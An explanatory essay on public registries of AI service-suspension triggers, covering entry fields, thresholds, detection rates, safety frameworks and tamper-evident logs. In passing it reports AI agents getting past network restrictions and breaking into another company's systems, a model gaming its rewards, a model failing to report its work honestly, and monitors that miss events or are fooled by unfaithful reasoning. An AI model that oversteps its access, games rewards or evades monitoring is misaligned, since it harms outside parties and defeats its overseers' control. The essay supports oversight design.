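# Public registries of the conditions under which AI services are suspended

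## What is a registry of suspension conditions, and does one exist?

A registry of suspension conditions would be a public list of the events or measurements that oblige an AI provider to turn a service off, cut it back or return to an older version, with a dated record of every change to the list. Most people use AI models over the internet, through a chat page or their own software, while the model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls. Whoever runs the service can turn it off.

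Each item on such a list is an entry. An invented one, for an AI coding assistant, might read:

> Entry 7, version 2, is in force from 1 March. If staff confirm three cases within seven days in which the assistant entered an outside computer system without permission, the company takes the assistant offline for all customers within four hours of the third confirmation. The head of operations is responsible. Service returns after an outside tester has failed to reproduce the behaviour in 1,000 attempts.

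The trigger is the event that creates the duty, here the third confirmed case in a week. Taking the assistant offline is a suspension, which makes a running service unavailable to everyone or to a defined group until the provider meets a condition for return. The entry's last sentence states this resumption condition. If the company ever acted on entry 7, it would publish an activation record, a dated note of what happened, what the company did and when.

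The version number also matters. If version 1 required action after a single case, customers would want to know that the company had since loosened the rule, and when. This is one reason to keep the registry as an append-only log, a record that accepts new items but in which nobody can remove or alter an old one without being noticed.

Entry 7 counts confirmed cases, and a company can only confirm cases that its monitoring detects. The detection rate is the share of relevant events that the monitoring detects. If that rate is one in ten, roughly thirty cases will have occurred by the time the company confirms the third.

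All of this assumes that a provider can suspend the service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the learned numbers that make it work, and run a private copy that the developer can't suspend. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to dangers that emerge after a model's launch, excludes such models because the restrictions it discusses are largely unenforceable for them.

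### Five kinds of pause

News reports use the word "pause" for at least five different events. Only three of them touch a service that people already use.

| Event | What the provider does | Effect on current users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspension | Makes a running service unavailable until it has met a condition for return | They lose access |
| Restriction | Keeps the service running but narrows who may use it, how much, or for what | Some lose access or functions |
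| Rollback | Replaces the running version of a model with an earlier one | They get an older model |
| Withheld release | Decides not to launch a new model | None |
| Pause in training | Stops work on a model still in development | None |

O'Brien and colleagues list twenty ways to restrict an AI model, in five groups, ranging from blocking individual users to destroying the model. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company learns that political operatives are using its model to destabilise a small country's government. The company reduces the number of prompts allowed per hour for everyone except customers it had already approved, such as emergency services. If it had cut off everyone else completely, the service would have been suspended for them but not for the approved customers, so a registry entry has to name the group that loses access. Returning to an earlier version of a model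 helps only if that version lacks the fault, and O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing several versions at once when it is unclear which ones are affected.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to launch its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in telling users about the work it had done, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. In late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. None of these decisions took away a model that customers already had.

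The labels sometimes overlap. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers a September incident in which an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) got around the network limits on its training run. OpenAI ended that run permanently. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and done further security testing. The pause began in training and had a public condition for resuming. In an older scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, developers likewise halt certain research when a model fails a set of evaluations and resume once they reach safety thresholds.

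The withdrawal of two Anthropic models from all users in June 2026, after a US government order, was a suspension. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses it as an opening example. Unlike withholding a release, which keeps a new product from customers, a suspension can break something they have already built.

### What the registry is not

The closest thing to a registry of suspension conditions is a safety framework, a developer's published policy that links dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. These policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add protection or halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of these policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards are insufficient. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk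 Reduction* (2024) sets out the underlying pattern: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer may deploy or store it only under certain protections. A registry entry has the same if-then form, but its "if" can be an event in a running service, such as a break-in or a run of bad outputs.

Terms of service mostly let a provider cut off individual customers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on models in use, distinguishes four powers: slowing access after misuse, suspending one customer, retiring a model version on a timetable, and shutting down the whole platform under specified catastrophic conditions. It cites standard procedures for retiring services on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Customers can therefore look up how a planned retirement works, but it is much harder for them to find out which faults in a model would lead a provider to suddenly withdraw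 it from everyone.

There are many registers of AI systems. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) cites a 2024 count of 69 active public algorithm repositories worldwide, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines the 409 systems in the Canadian government's first register, from November 2025. These registers list systems, not the conditions for stopping them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering individual AI agents and adding a legal instrument for revoking them, but that register would also list what might be stopped rather than the conditions for stopping it. The US inventories lack persistent identifiers, so outsiders struggle to follow a system from one year to the next. A registry of suspension conditions would have the same problem if it renumbered its entries.

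An incident database collects reports, written after the event, of harm or near harm involving an AI system. It does not include providers' commitments about how they will respond to future incidents.

Repeated searches of research papers, news and the web had found no full registry of suspension conditions by early December 2026. This is unsurprising given the legal background. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, and when operation may resume.

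### The two nearest proposals

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep a central database of the most capable AI models. Developers would register a model before releasing it and check the entry twice a year. They would report, among other things, the model's size, the computing power used to train it, its security measures and the results of any evaluations. A developer that failed to register could be fined a share of its annual turnover, and businesses could use only registered models.

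Most of that has little to do with suspension, but the section on monitoring after release is much more relevant. Developers would tell the government which safety measures they track, what thresholds trigger a response, what the response is, and how they review the arrangement. The first three items would make up most of a registry entry.

Secrecy is one of two features that keep the proposal from being a registry of triggers. Only approved officials would see the contents, and the public could check only whether a given model was registered. McKernon and colleagues worry that a public registry would expose commercial secrets and help attackers, and they add that a private one would be quicker to set up and meet less resistance from developers. Their examples of hazardous information include data centre locations, model design and capability test results, but not response thresholds, although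 an attacker who knew a threshold could try to stay just under it.

The proposal also doesn't require developers to stop when a threshold is reached. McKernon and colleagues leave out licensing and mandatory standards because they judged the science of AI safety testing too immature to enforce. A developer would have to report its thresholds but could set them anywhere, and it would be fined for failing to register, not for failing to act. They suggest that a registry could later support stronger rules, including mandatory off-switches.

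The second proposal has the opposite balance, with plenty of force and rather vague conditions. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, would give each use of an AI system a machine-readable licence. The unit is a deployment: a particular model with its data, permitted actions, human supervision, shutdown controls and intended use, judged for one jurisdiction and one field, such as healthcare in the European Union. The deployment gets five scores from 0 to 100, for risk (R), alignment with intended goals and rules (A), effects on third parties (E), human control (C) and auditability (T). The basic rule for approval is

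min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ,

where τ stands for the thresholds that the jurisdiction sets for that field. Every score has to pass, so excellent records cannot make up for a shutdown control that does not work. Where human safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must pass as well.

Saparning defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, but a high risk score passes. Read literally, the rule would favour the most dangerous systems. Elsewhere in the proposal, a falling risk score counts as deterioration, so a higher score must be meant to indicate a safer system. The score for effects on third parties has to be reversed in the same way.

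An approved deployment receives a digitally signed, time-limited certificate that a hospital or insurer could check automatically. The issuer can revoke or suspend it for a material incident, inaccurate or incomplete evidence, a change in the system beyond its approved scope, or new thresholds from the regulator. The authorisation also ends automatically if a score drops below its threshold. Revocations appear in public transparency logs, and Saparning expects insurers to do much of the enforcement by refusing to cover systems without a valid certificate.

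This design gets several parts of a registry right. It attaches consequences to numerical thresholds, and its log of revocations would work much like a set of activation records. But it gives no number for "material incident", and a customer could hardly work out which real-world event would lower a control score from 71 to 69. It also sets no notice period for people who depend on the system and no condition for restoring a suspended certificate. Because each certificate covers one use in one jurisdiction, a general chatbot would presumably need a great many. The design is one author's proposal, and nobody has put it into use.

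More recently, in *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) asked AI laboratories to publish three things: who has the power to stop what, a register of consequential decisions, and a "line", meaning a rule set in advance for which checks must be complete before the next major step. A laboratory could do this immediately and on its own. But the line mostly governs the next training run or release, and the register records decisions after they are made, so customers would learn little about what might interrupt a service they use.

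### Why people want a list, and why some would rather not have one

The most practical reason is that customers depend on these services. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break the applications customers have built on a model, and that in some industries this could cause deaths or large financial losses. They want developers to prepare fallbacks and to state in contracts that such interruptions may happen. A hospital that had read entry 7 would know that it might have only hours of warning before a suspension, though not the date, and could keep a second supplier or a manual procedure ready.

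A list also lets outsiders hold a provider to its stated conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer for promising to "pause development when necessary" without specifying what would make a pause necessary, which makes the promise very hard to break. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for answers that contain a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that no one has. They also point out that a company that publicly crosses its own published line has to explain itself, and the same reasoning applies to suspension triggers.

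Written suspension conditions could also reduce improvisation in an emergency, which would have helped in OpenAI's September incident. The training run did not stop automatically as expected, and this led to confusion over whether it should have stopped at all. Staff halted it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. But OpenAI evidently had some kind of automatic rule, and the confusion began when the mechanism failed, so writing the condition down is not enough.

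The opposing view is that people on the spot handle unforeseen dangers better than any list of triggers. A list can cover only the dangers people have thought of so far, and users keep finding new ways to extend a model months after its launch. O'Brien and colleagues favour triggers set in advance, but would also keep manual stops for problems that thresholds miss and for cases that need careful deliberation.

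The largest incident of 2026 is awkward for both sides. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got past network restrictions and eventually broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues say engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The agents also set up their own message board, and hardly anyone would have written a trigger for that. But a crude rule about any unauthorised internet access could have applied in May, whereas a decision based on judgment had to wait until engineers understood what was happening. Such a rule can also cause false alarms. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a low threshold disrupts safe work, while a high one lets danger through.

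They also observe that a rule set in advance still leaves room for judgment, because somebody has to decide what the trigger means, how to measure it and whether it has really occurred. The choice between a list and human judgment is therefore less stark than it sounds. A registry could include an entry that lets a named person suspend the service for any reason the other entries don't cover, provided that the reason goes into the activation record afterwards. A harder problem arises when nothing on the list has happened but something still looks wrong. Staff may take the absence of a listed condition as permission to carry on, and a provider that loses money every hour the service is offline has good reason to interpret it that way.

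## What must an entry contain?

Entry 7, the invented rule for a coding assistant, is four sentences long, and a provider that wanted to avoid acting on it would have plenty of room. It could argue that last week's model update falls outside the rule, take a month to confirm the third case, or keep its largest customer online. A fuller version, with thirteen fields, closes most of these gaps:

| Field | Entry 7, version 3 |
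| --- | --- |
| Service and model version | The coding assistant, on every model version that customers can select |
| Hazard | The assistant breaks into computer systems that belong to outsiders |
| Measurement, and who makes it | The company's monitoring looks for entries into outside systems without the owner's permission, and its security team reviews each alert |
| Threshold and time window | Three cases in any period of seven days |
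| Standard of evidence | A case counts 24 hours after the alert unless the reviewers have shown that the alert was false or that the owner had agreed |
| Who decides | The head of operations, or the security lead on duty if the head does not answer within 30 minutes |
| Action | The company takes the assistant offline, cancels its queued jobs and revokes its logins |
| Deadline | Four hours after the third case counts |
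| Users covered | All customers |
| Notice and fallback | Hospitals and emergency services hear first, by telephone; an older tool with no network access stays available |
| Resumption condition | An outside tester fails to reproduce the behaviour in 1,000 attempts |
| Permitted exceptions | Staff investigating the fault may use the assistant for up to 14 days |
| Activation record | The company publishes it within two days of the suspension |

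Much of this scheme comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who also asked developers to record who has authority to act and to set a very high standard for bringing a dangerous model back. Their own sample trigger is less detailed. It covers a model that makes biological weapons easier to design, and its threshold is "demonstrable evidence" that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless agent that requires similar capabilities to design. The company then calls an emergency meeting and decides to keep only safety-critical customers on the model, moving everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

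That sample has no deadline and does not specify who judges the evidence. The first step in the response is a meeting, so a company could hold the meeting, decide to do nothing, and still claim that it had followed the rule.

### What counts as an event

If an entry doesn't give the model version, people will dispute whether earlier cases still count. A company with two cases against it could release a minor update and start again from zero.

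Listing the hazard alongside the measurement helps outsiders see when a company is measuring the wrong thing. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, listed loss of control over AI among its hazards and made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post in the newsletter AI Lab Watch about an earlier xAI document with the same threshold, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment (an AI system pursuing harmful goals of its own on a large scale). This objection would be harder to make if xAI had published the number without the hazard.

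A sensible measurement can still be very ambiguous. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model working on one user's task hijacks other users' requests. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of requests get unrelated answers, and the share rises to about 30% over the next hour. Only people can mark an answer as unsatisfactory, and they see only a tenth of these bad answers because software consumes the rest. An automatic limit of 3% unsatisfactory responses then cuts off everyone except a few essential customers.

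O'Brien and colleagues don't specify which responses the 3% limit applies to. Suppose people see a tenth of all responses and mark every bad one they see, and 15% of responses are bad. If the limit applies to all responses, the reading is 1.5%, and the service stays up until 30% of responses are bad. If it applies only to responses that people saw, the reading is 15%, and the limit should take effect almost at once.

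The time window needs the same care. Version 3 of entry 7 covers "any period of seven days" because, with calendar weeks, a provider could have two cases on Sunday and two on Monday without reaching three in either week. Without a window, a large service would eventually reach three cases however safe it was. A short window can miss patient attackers, who space out their actions so that defenders never connect them. A second entry with a higher count over several months would help catch them.

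Rules that suspend service after a set number of incidents in a given period have already been written for individual users, and they leave the service running for everyone else. Perez describes a Californian bill, never enacted, that would have stopped a companion chatbot from replying to a user who credibly expressed crisis twice within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. Chinese technical requirements for generative AI provide for suspending a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day.

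### Proof and authority

The earlier version of entry 7 was weak because its four-hour clock started only when the company confirmed a third case. A company that never confirmed a third case never had to act. Version 3 counts every alert as a case after 24 hours unless the reviewers have cleared it. They will clear some for good reasons. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish real incidents from false alarms and from approved activity, such as a test in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems.

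The US government and Anthropic disagreed about evidence, among other things, when the government forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026. According to Perez, the government pointed to a demonstrated method of getting around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models offered comparable capability, and that nobody had shown any harm. Nobody had decided beforehand whether a demonstration was enough or whether harm had to follow. A company's registry couldn't bind a government acting on national security grounds, but it could state which standard applies to the company's own triggers.

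The next field should name the person who decides whether to suspend the service, and a deputy. In the hijacking scenario, the chief executive and the head of information security are asleep when the team on duty finishes its analysis at five in the morning. The team's leader consults the response plan and shuts the model down without waiting for them. If the plan had not covered this, the leader would have had to wake someone up or risk their own job by acting alone.

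Whoever has the authority to suspend a service must be able to prove it. Perez recounts a documented case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. Publishing the name of the person with this authority would help impostors, so it is probably safer to publish the job title instead. The provider should also have a way to check a suspension order that doesn't depend on the system being suspended.

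### What users lose, and for how long

A vague action field, such as "appropriate measures", would let a company respond to a break-in with a warning label. Requiring full withdrawal after every alert would be just as bad, because false alarms are expensive and staff who see too many of them stop paying attention. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses, like filtering the model's output, and a high one for a shutdown. One hazard may therefore need two or three entries. For example, the company might disable the assistant's network access after one case and take the assistant offline after three.

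A deadline needs a starting point as well as a length, and it has to be possible to meet. Perez reports that Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires developers to describe how they would roll back a system or turn off its features, including how long each would take to reach every place where the system runs. If that takes six hours, the developer cannot meet a four-hour deadline.

The group of users an entry covers must be one the provider can separate from its other users. The June order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so everyone lost access. An entry that covered "users in high-risk industries" would have the same problem at any company that doesn't record its customers' industries.

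Notice and fallback matter most to customers who could come to serious harm. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that providers keep customer records so they can warn safety-critical users first, then reach individual subscribers by email and a public announcement. The fallback may be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that a contract guaranteeing a minimum amount of time online, with no exception for emergencies, could put a provider under pressure to bring back a dangerous model early. If the entry leaves out these details, the provider and its customers will be arguing about refunds and responsibility during the outage.

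Exceptions need limits because the customers who most deserve them may also be the most exposed to harm. In the hijacking scenario, essential customers kept their access, and about 15% of their requests continued to get unrelated answers until the full shutdown. In another scenario, attackers have learned to get past a model's safeguards, and the company decides against exempting its approved customers because the attackers could break into their accounts. Without a list of exceptions, a provider could invent an exception for its most profitable customer when a suspension happens.

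An entry should state a condition for resuming the service, because without one the provider alone decides when the service is safe. The condition in entry 7, 1,000 clean attempts in a row, is weaker evidence than it seems. An assistant that broke into an outside system on one job in 334 would still pass about 5% of the time, and on a service that handles 100,000 jobs a day it would break in about 300 times daily. A tester who tries hard to provoke the behaviour learns more than one who repeats ordinary jobs, so the entry should describe the attempts as well as count them.

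Finally, an entry must contain an activation record. Perez notes that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed two unannounced pauses in its own training earlier that year, one in February, after it found that a model was gaming its rewards, and another in April. Customers had little need to know about pauses in training. Silence about a suspension trigger would be more serious, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the trigger had never occurred or the company had ignored it.

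### What the thirteen fields miss

Perez divides any stop, from pressing an escalator's red button to withdrawing an AI model, into four dimensions: the technical means of stopping, the authority to do it, the evidence that justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. These dimensions are a useful test of the list because they don't come from a software company and were devised with escalators and chemical plants in mind as well as AI. Entry 7 covers authority and evidence reasonably well but has gaps on the technical means and on whose knowledge counts.

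Suspending an AI agent is technically difficult because it doesn't run in one place. Perez identifies six points at which someone could halt it: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control these points. If the provider stops the model, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If someone cuts off a tool, the program may retry or find another way to do the task. Halting the agent also doesn't undo messages already sent or payments already made.

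This is why version 3 cancels queued jobs and revokes logins. Those steps still aren't enough if the assistant's program runs on customers' own machines and uses their passwords. The action field should state what the provider can't stop, so that customers know they have to stop it themselves.

Whose knowledge counts is a more awkward question. Under entry 7, the company's staff review the cases its own monitoring finds, so all the evidence against the company comes from the company itself. Perez finds the same arrangement in almost every AI governance instrument in the survey. Even the Californian chatbot bill defined its human moderator as an employee or agent of the operator.

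Outsiders sometimes know about an incident before the AI company does. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If entry 7 had applied, the official count would have stayed at zero for those four days, even though Hugging Face knew about the break-in.

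The measurement field should accept outside reports and set a deadline for the provider to answer them. But it can't treat them exactly like the provider's own alerts. If any report counted after 24 hours unless the provider disproved it, a competitor could shut the service down with three invented reports. Requiring access logs or similar evidence with each report would make that harder, but would exclude victims who have none.

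### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced a rule that comes close to a complete entry, although it governs work inside the company rather than a service that customers use. It also announced a two-week pause in some training. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

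OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The monitoring requirement fills many of the fields in an entry, including the hazard, the measurement, the action and the deadline. It covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol, plus all use of its Astra model with tools. Its standard of evidence is the best part, because uncertainty leads to a pause. Staff don't need to prove that something is wrong, which is hard to do in half an hour, and they can't keep an activity going by failing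 to reach a conclusion.

OpenAI gives no condition for resuming a paused activity and does not commit to publishing a record of each pause. Three teams share the decision, and no single person is responsible for it. The words "aim" and "expected" are also weaker than a requirement, and manually halting a training run in September was slow, which suggests that staff may miss the deadline.

Both half-hours also depend on the monitoring detecting something. The automated investigators read the model's written reasoning where it is available, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that such reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI told Fortune that it knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it. But it hasn't given a detection rate for the rule, and the two half-hours are difficult to interpret without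 one.

### Five events in a week

A hypothetical rule shows how much difference the detection rate makes. A provider suspends its service if its monitoring detects five or more severe events in a calendar week. Assume that events happen independently of one another and at a steady average rate, so that the weekly number follows a Poisson distribution. If λ is the average number of events detected per week, the chance that the rule fires in a given week is

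P = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24),

and the average wait until it fires is 1/P weeks.

| Situation | Events per week | Share detected | λ | Chance of suspension in a week | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 1 | All | 1 | 0.37% | 273 weeks |
| Events have tripled | 3 | All | 3 | 18.5% | 5.4 weeks |
| Events have tripled | 3 | Half | 1.5 | 1.9% | 54 weeks |

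With perfect monitoring, this rule works quite well. A false suspension, in which nothing has changed and five events happen to fall in the same week, occurs about once every five years. If the danger triples, the provider suspends the service after a little over five weeks on average, by which time about 16 events have occurred.

When monitoring detects only half the events, the wait is ten times as long, about a year, and about 160 events occur in the meantime. Customers reading the registry would see the same rule in both cases.

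The provider could make up for weak monitoring by lowering the threshold. If it detects half the events and suspends at three a week, it catches the tripled rate in about 5.2 weeks. But false suspensions then interrupt customers' service about every 70 weeks instead of every 273. Better monitoring costs money, though. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activities it monitors.

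Real events will be less regular than the table assumes. Once someone publishes a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, many people may try it on the same day, and the rule would fire sooner than the table suggests. A careful attacker would spread the events out. The detection rate is also hard to know, since nobody can count the events that monitoring missed. A provider can stage events and see how many it catches, but these will mostly resemble the ones its staff already know to look for, so the measured rate will probably be too high.

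A customer can learn very little from "five a week" unless the provider also publishes the detection rate and how it estimated that rate. Even a rough estimate would be much better than none. The detection rate is therefore a fourteenth field, and probably the one that providers will least want to fill in.

### Numbers or judgment

Some published conditions don't include a number. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if they don't find its risks acceptable. As Perez points out, each company decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

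The newer framework from xAI (2026) is looser still. If the company determines that letting a system run would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the likelihood of a risk, it "may" temporarily shut the system down until it has a more targeted response. Because of the word "may", xAI could make that determination and keep the system running, so strictly speaking this isn't a trigger. The framework's chapters on risk management and incident reporting also omit the numerical limits xAI had published six months earlier, including a requirement that its models answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

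A numerical threshold works better when events recur, reviewers can recognise them without much argument, and each does limited harm. Spam campaigns, leaks of customer data and minor break-ins might qualify. A threshold is also valuable when whoever decides has a strong financial reason to wait, as a provider nearly always does.

Judgment is easier to defend for rare or unfamiliar dangers. Waiting for five pathogen designs in a week would be absurd, and even with a threshold of one, someone would have to decide whether a particular design would work. The evidence may also be of different kinds that can't be counted together, such as a worrying internal test, a warning from an intelligence agency and a few odd reports from customers. Separate rules for each kind might never trigger a suspension.

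A judgment trigger still needs most of the other fields. OpenAI's thirty-minute rule suggests a way to combine judgment with measurement. A measurement triggers a short deadline for people to make a judgment, and the activity stops if they can't. The same approach would improve xAI's clause without adding a numerical threshold. The company could name the person who makes the determination, give that person 24 hours from the first serious report, replace "may" with "will", and take the system offline if the time runs out.

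## How can the list be published so that changes show?

A provider might raise entry 7's threshold from three cases to ten after a bad month and want to hide the change. Careful record-keeping is enough to show the change if the provider is honest, but otherwise readers need copies or proofs that the provider cannot alter.

### Numbers, dates and reasons

Each entry should have a permanent number. If the provider retires entry 7, it should never reuse that number, and if it splits the entry in two, both new entries should refer to the old one. A name is a poor substitute because its meaning can change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, uses "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, to grade protections. Until October 2024 the term also referred to models, so "ASL-3" has different meanings in the 2023 and 2025 versions.

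Each version of an entry needs an effective date, a reason for the change and a marked-up comparison with the previous version, and old versions have to stay online. Fixed fields make the comparison much easier to read, because readers are more likely to notice "Threshold: was three cases, now ten" than the same edit inside a rewritten paragraph.

Anthropic does most of this on its policy page. In November 2026 the page offered all nine versions of the policy, from 1.0 (September 2023) to 3.4 (July 2026), each with its effective date. Versions 2.2 and 3.1 through 3.4 came with a marked-up comparison, but 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0 did not. Version 1.0 had no predecessor to compare it with.

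The missing comparisons include those for both revisions large enough to get a new main version number. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a marked-up copy would have been almost entirely crossed-out text. Anthropic (2026) instead published an essay explaining its thinking, and Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, compared the old and new policies in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. But an essay covers what its writer considers important. A reader looking for a particular promise would get more use from a table that put each old commitment beside its replacement or the word "dropped". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, does something similar by showing its August and November versions side by side. The newer version adds a section for a changelog.

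A company's summary of its own changes can be misleading even when the company isn't hiding anything. Anthropic said on its web page that version 3.1 of its policy made two minor updates, and that neither significantly changed the policy's substance. In the changelog at the back of the policy, it listed three updates and acknowledged that one "involves some substantive changes".

A dropped promise is even easier to overlook. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025, when Anthropic launched its first model with ASL-3 protections, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had removed this promise and that the version history page did not flag the removal. Obsolete later added that a marked-up PDF linked from the page discussed the change. Anthropic had also recorded the change in the changelog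 of version 2.1, two months before the launch. The web summary of that version mentions the new commitment that replaced the promise but not the promise itself. A registry should therefore give every removal its own line in the change notes.

OpenAI drew a similar complaint when it updated its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi warned readers not to rely on the framework's Appendix A as a changelog because it was incomplete. According to Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular purpose). A word-by-word comparison of the two versions would show changes even if the company left them out of its changelog.

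Anthropic keeps its best records for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. When the company completes or meaningfully changes a goal, it archives the old version in *Previous goals* (2026) with the target date, the outcome and an explanation. One goal was to list, by 15 May 2026, what extreme security practices would require. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September and explained that it was putting the resources into a broader security effort.

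Another of Anthropic's goals, on keeping its models in line with its published principles for their behaviour, was due on 1 October and retired on 19 October. Anthropic conceded that it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than intended, and that it no longer routinely ran one of the promised checks, which had found nothing new. Readers of the archive can tell that Anthropic retired this goal without fully meeting it, and they would need the same information about a retired trigger.

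The archive also helps with small errors. In June, for example, the live Roadmap gave the new deadline for the security list as 15 September in one place and 30 September in another (Anthropic, 2026).

Much of this is good practice that Anthropic hasn't promised to continue. It has promised to keep past Roadmaps online, but only the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so it could take down the other eight versions without breaking its word. It has also slightly loosened its promise about timing. Version 2.1 of the policy committed the company to publishing changes before they took effect, while version 3.4 allows publication on the same day. In a registry, a stricter trigger should probably apply at once, but a provider could easily give its customers 30 days' notice before loosening one.

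### Copies the provider doesn't control

An outside index can record things a company would leave off its own page. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with published safety frameworks. It also named six that had not yet published one, despite agreeing to do so under the commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

By November 2026, METR was listing every version of Anthropic's policy by month. Its nine versions match the nine on Anthropic's page, so a reader comparing the two lists would notice if the company removed one. But an index organised by version number would not show edits that a company made without issuing a new number.

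Automatic copying catches that kind of edit. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks the terms of online services, uses software to download documents several times a day. It publishes every version, gives each change an identifier, and shows deleted words in red and added words in green. One of its collections covers generative AI services in the European Union and has included twice-daily checks of 56 documents from 12 services since 11 November 2025. The same software could check a suspension registry just as often and would normally detect a silent edit within half a day.

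Such archives need somebody to keep running them. A larger collection at Open Terms Archive, with 141 documents from 48 generative AI services, began in September 2023 as part of a university law clinic's research project. Volunteers took it over when the project finished, and tracking ended on 1 December 2025.

Readers also have to trust whoever keeps the copies. If an archive and the company have different texts for March, readers can't tell from the texts alone which one is wrong.

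### How an append-only log works

An append-only log can settle that kind of dispute by calculation. The best-known system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe its second version, an experimental protocol, in *RFC 9162* and note that the same mechanism could log any kind of digital data.

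The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can feasibly find two texts that share a hash.

Suppose a company's log has four items:

1. Entry 7, version 1 (suspend after one case)
2. Entry 7, version 2 (suspend after three cases in seven days)
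3. An activation record
4. Entry 7, version 3 (the version with thirteen fields)

To change an entry, the company adds a new item and leaves the old one in place. It hashes each of the four items to get a, b, c and d. It then joins a and b and hashes the result to get g, does the same with c and d to get h, and does the same with g and h to get k.

```
            k
          /   \
        g       h
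       / \     / \
      a   b   c   d
      |   |   |   |
      1   2   3   4
```

This structure is a Merkle tree, and k is its root. The company digitally signs, dates and publishes the root. If anyone alters item 1, then a changes, which changes g, which changes k. A reader who has saved k (64 characters, with a common hash function) can therefore detect a change to any item. Laurie and colleagues also put one marker in front of an item before hashing it and a different marker in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an item.

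A customer can confirm that the activation record is in the log without the other three items. The company sends the hashes d and g. The customer hashes the record to get c, combines c with d to get h, combines g with h, and checks that the result is k. Doubling the log adds one hash to this proof, so four items need two hashes, 1,024 need ten, and a million need about twenty.

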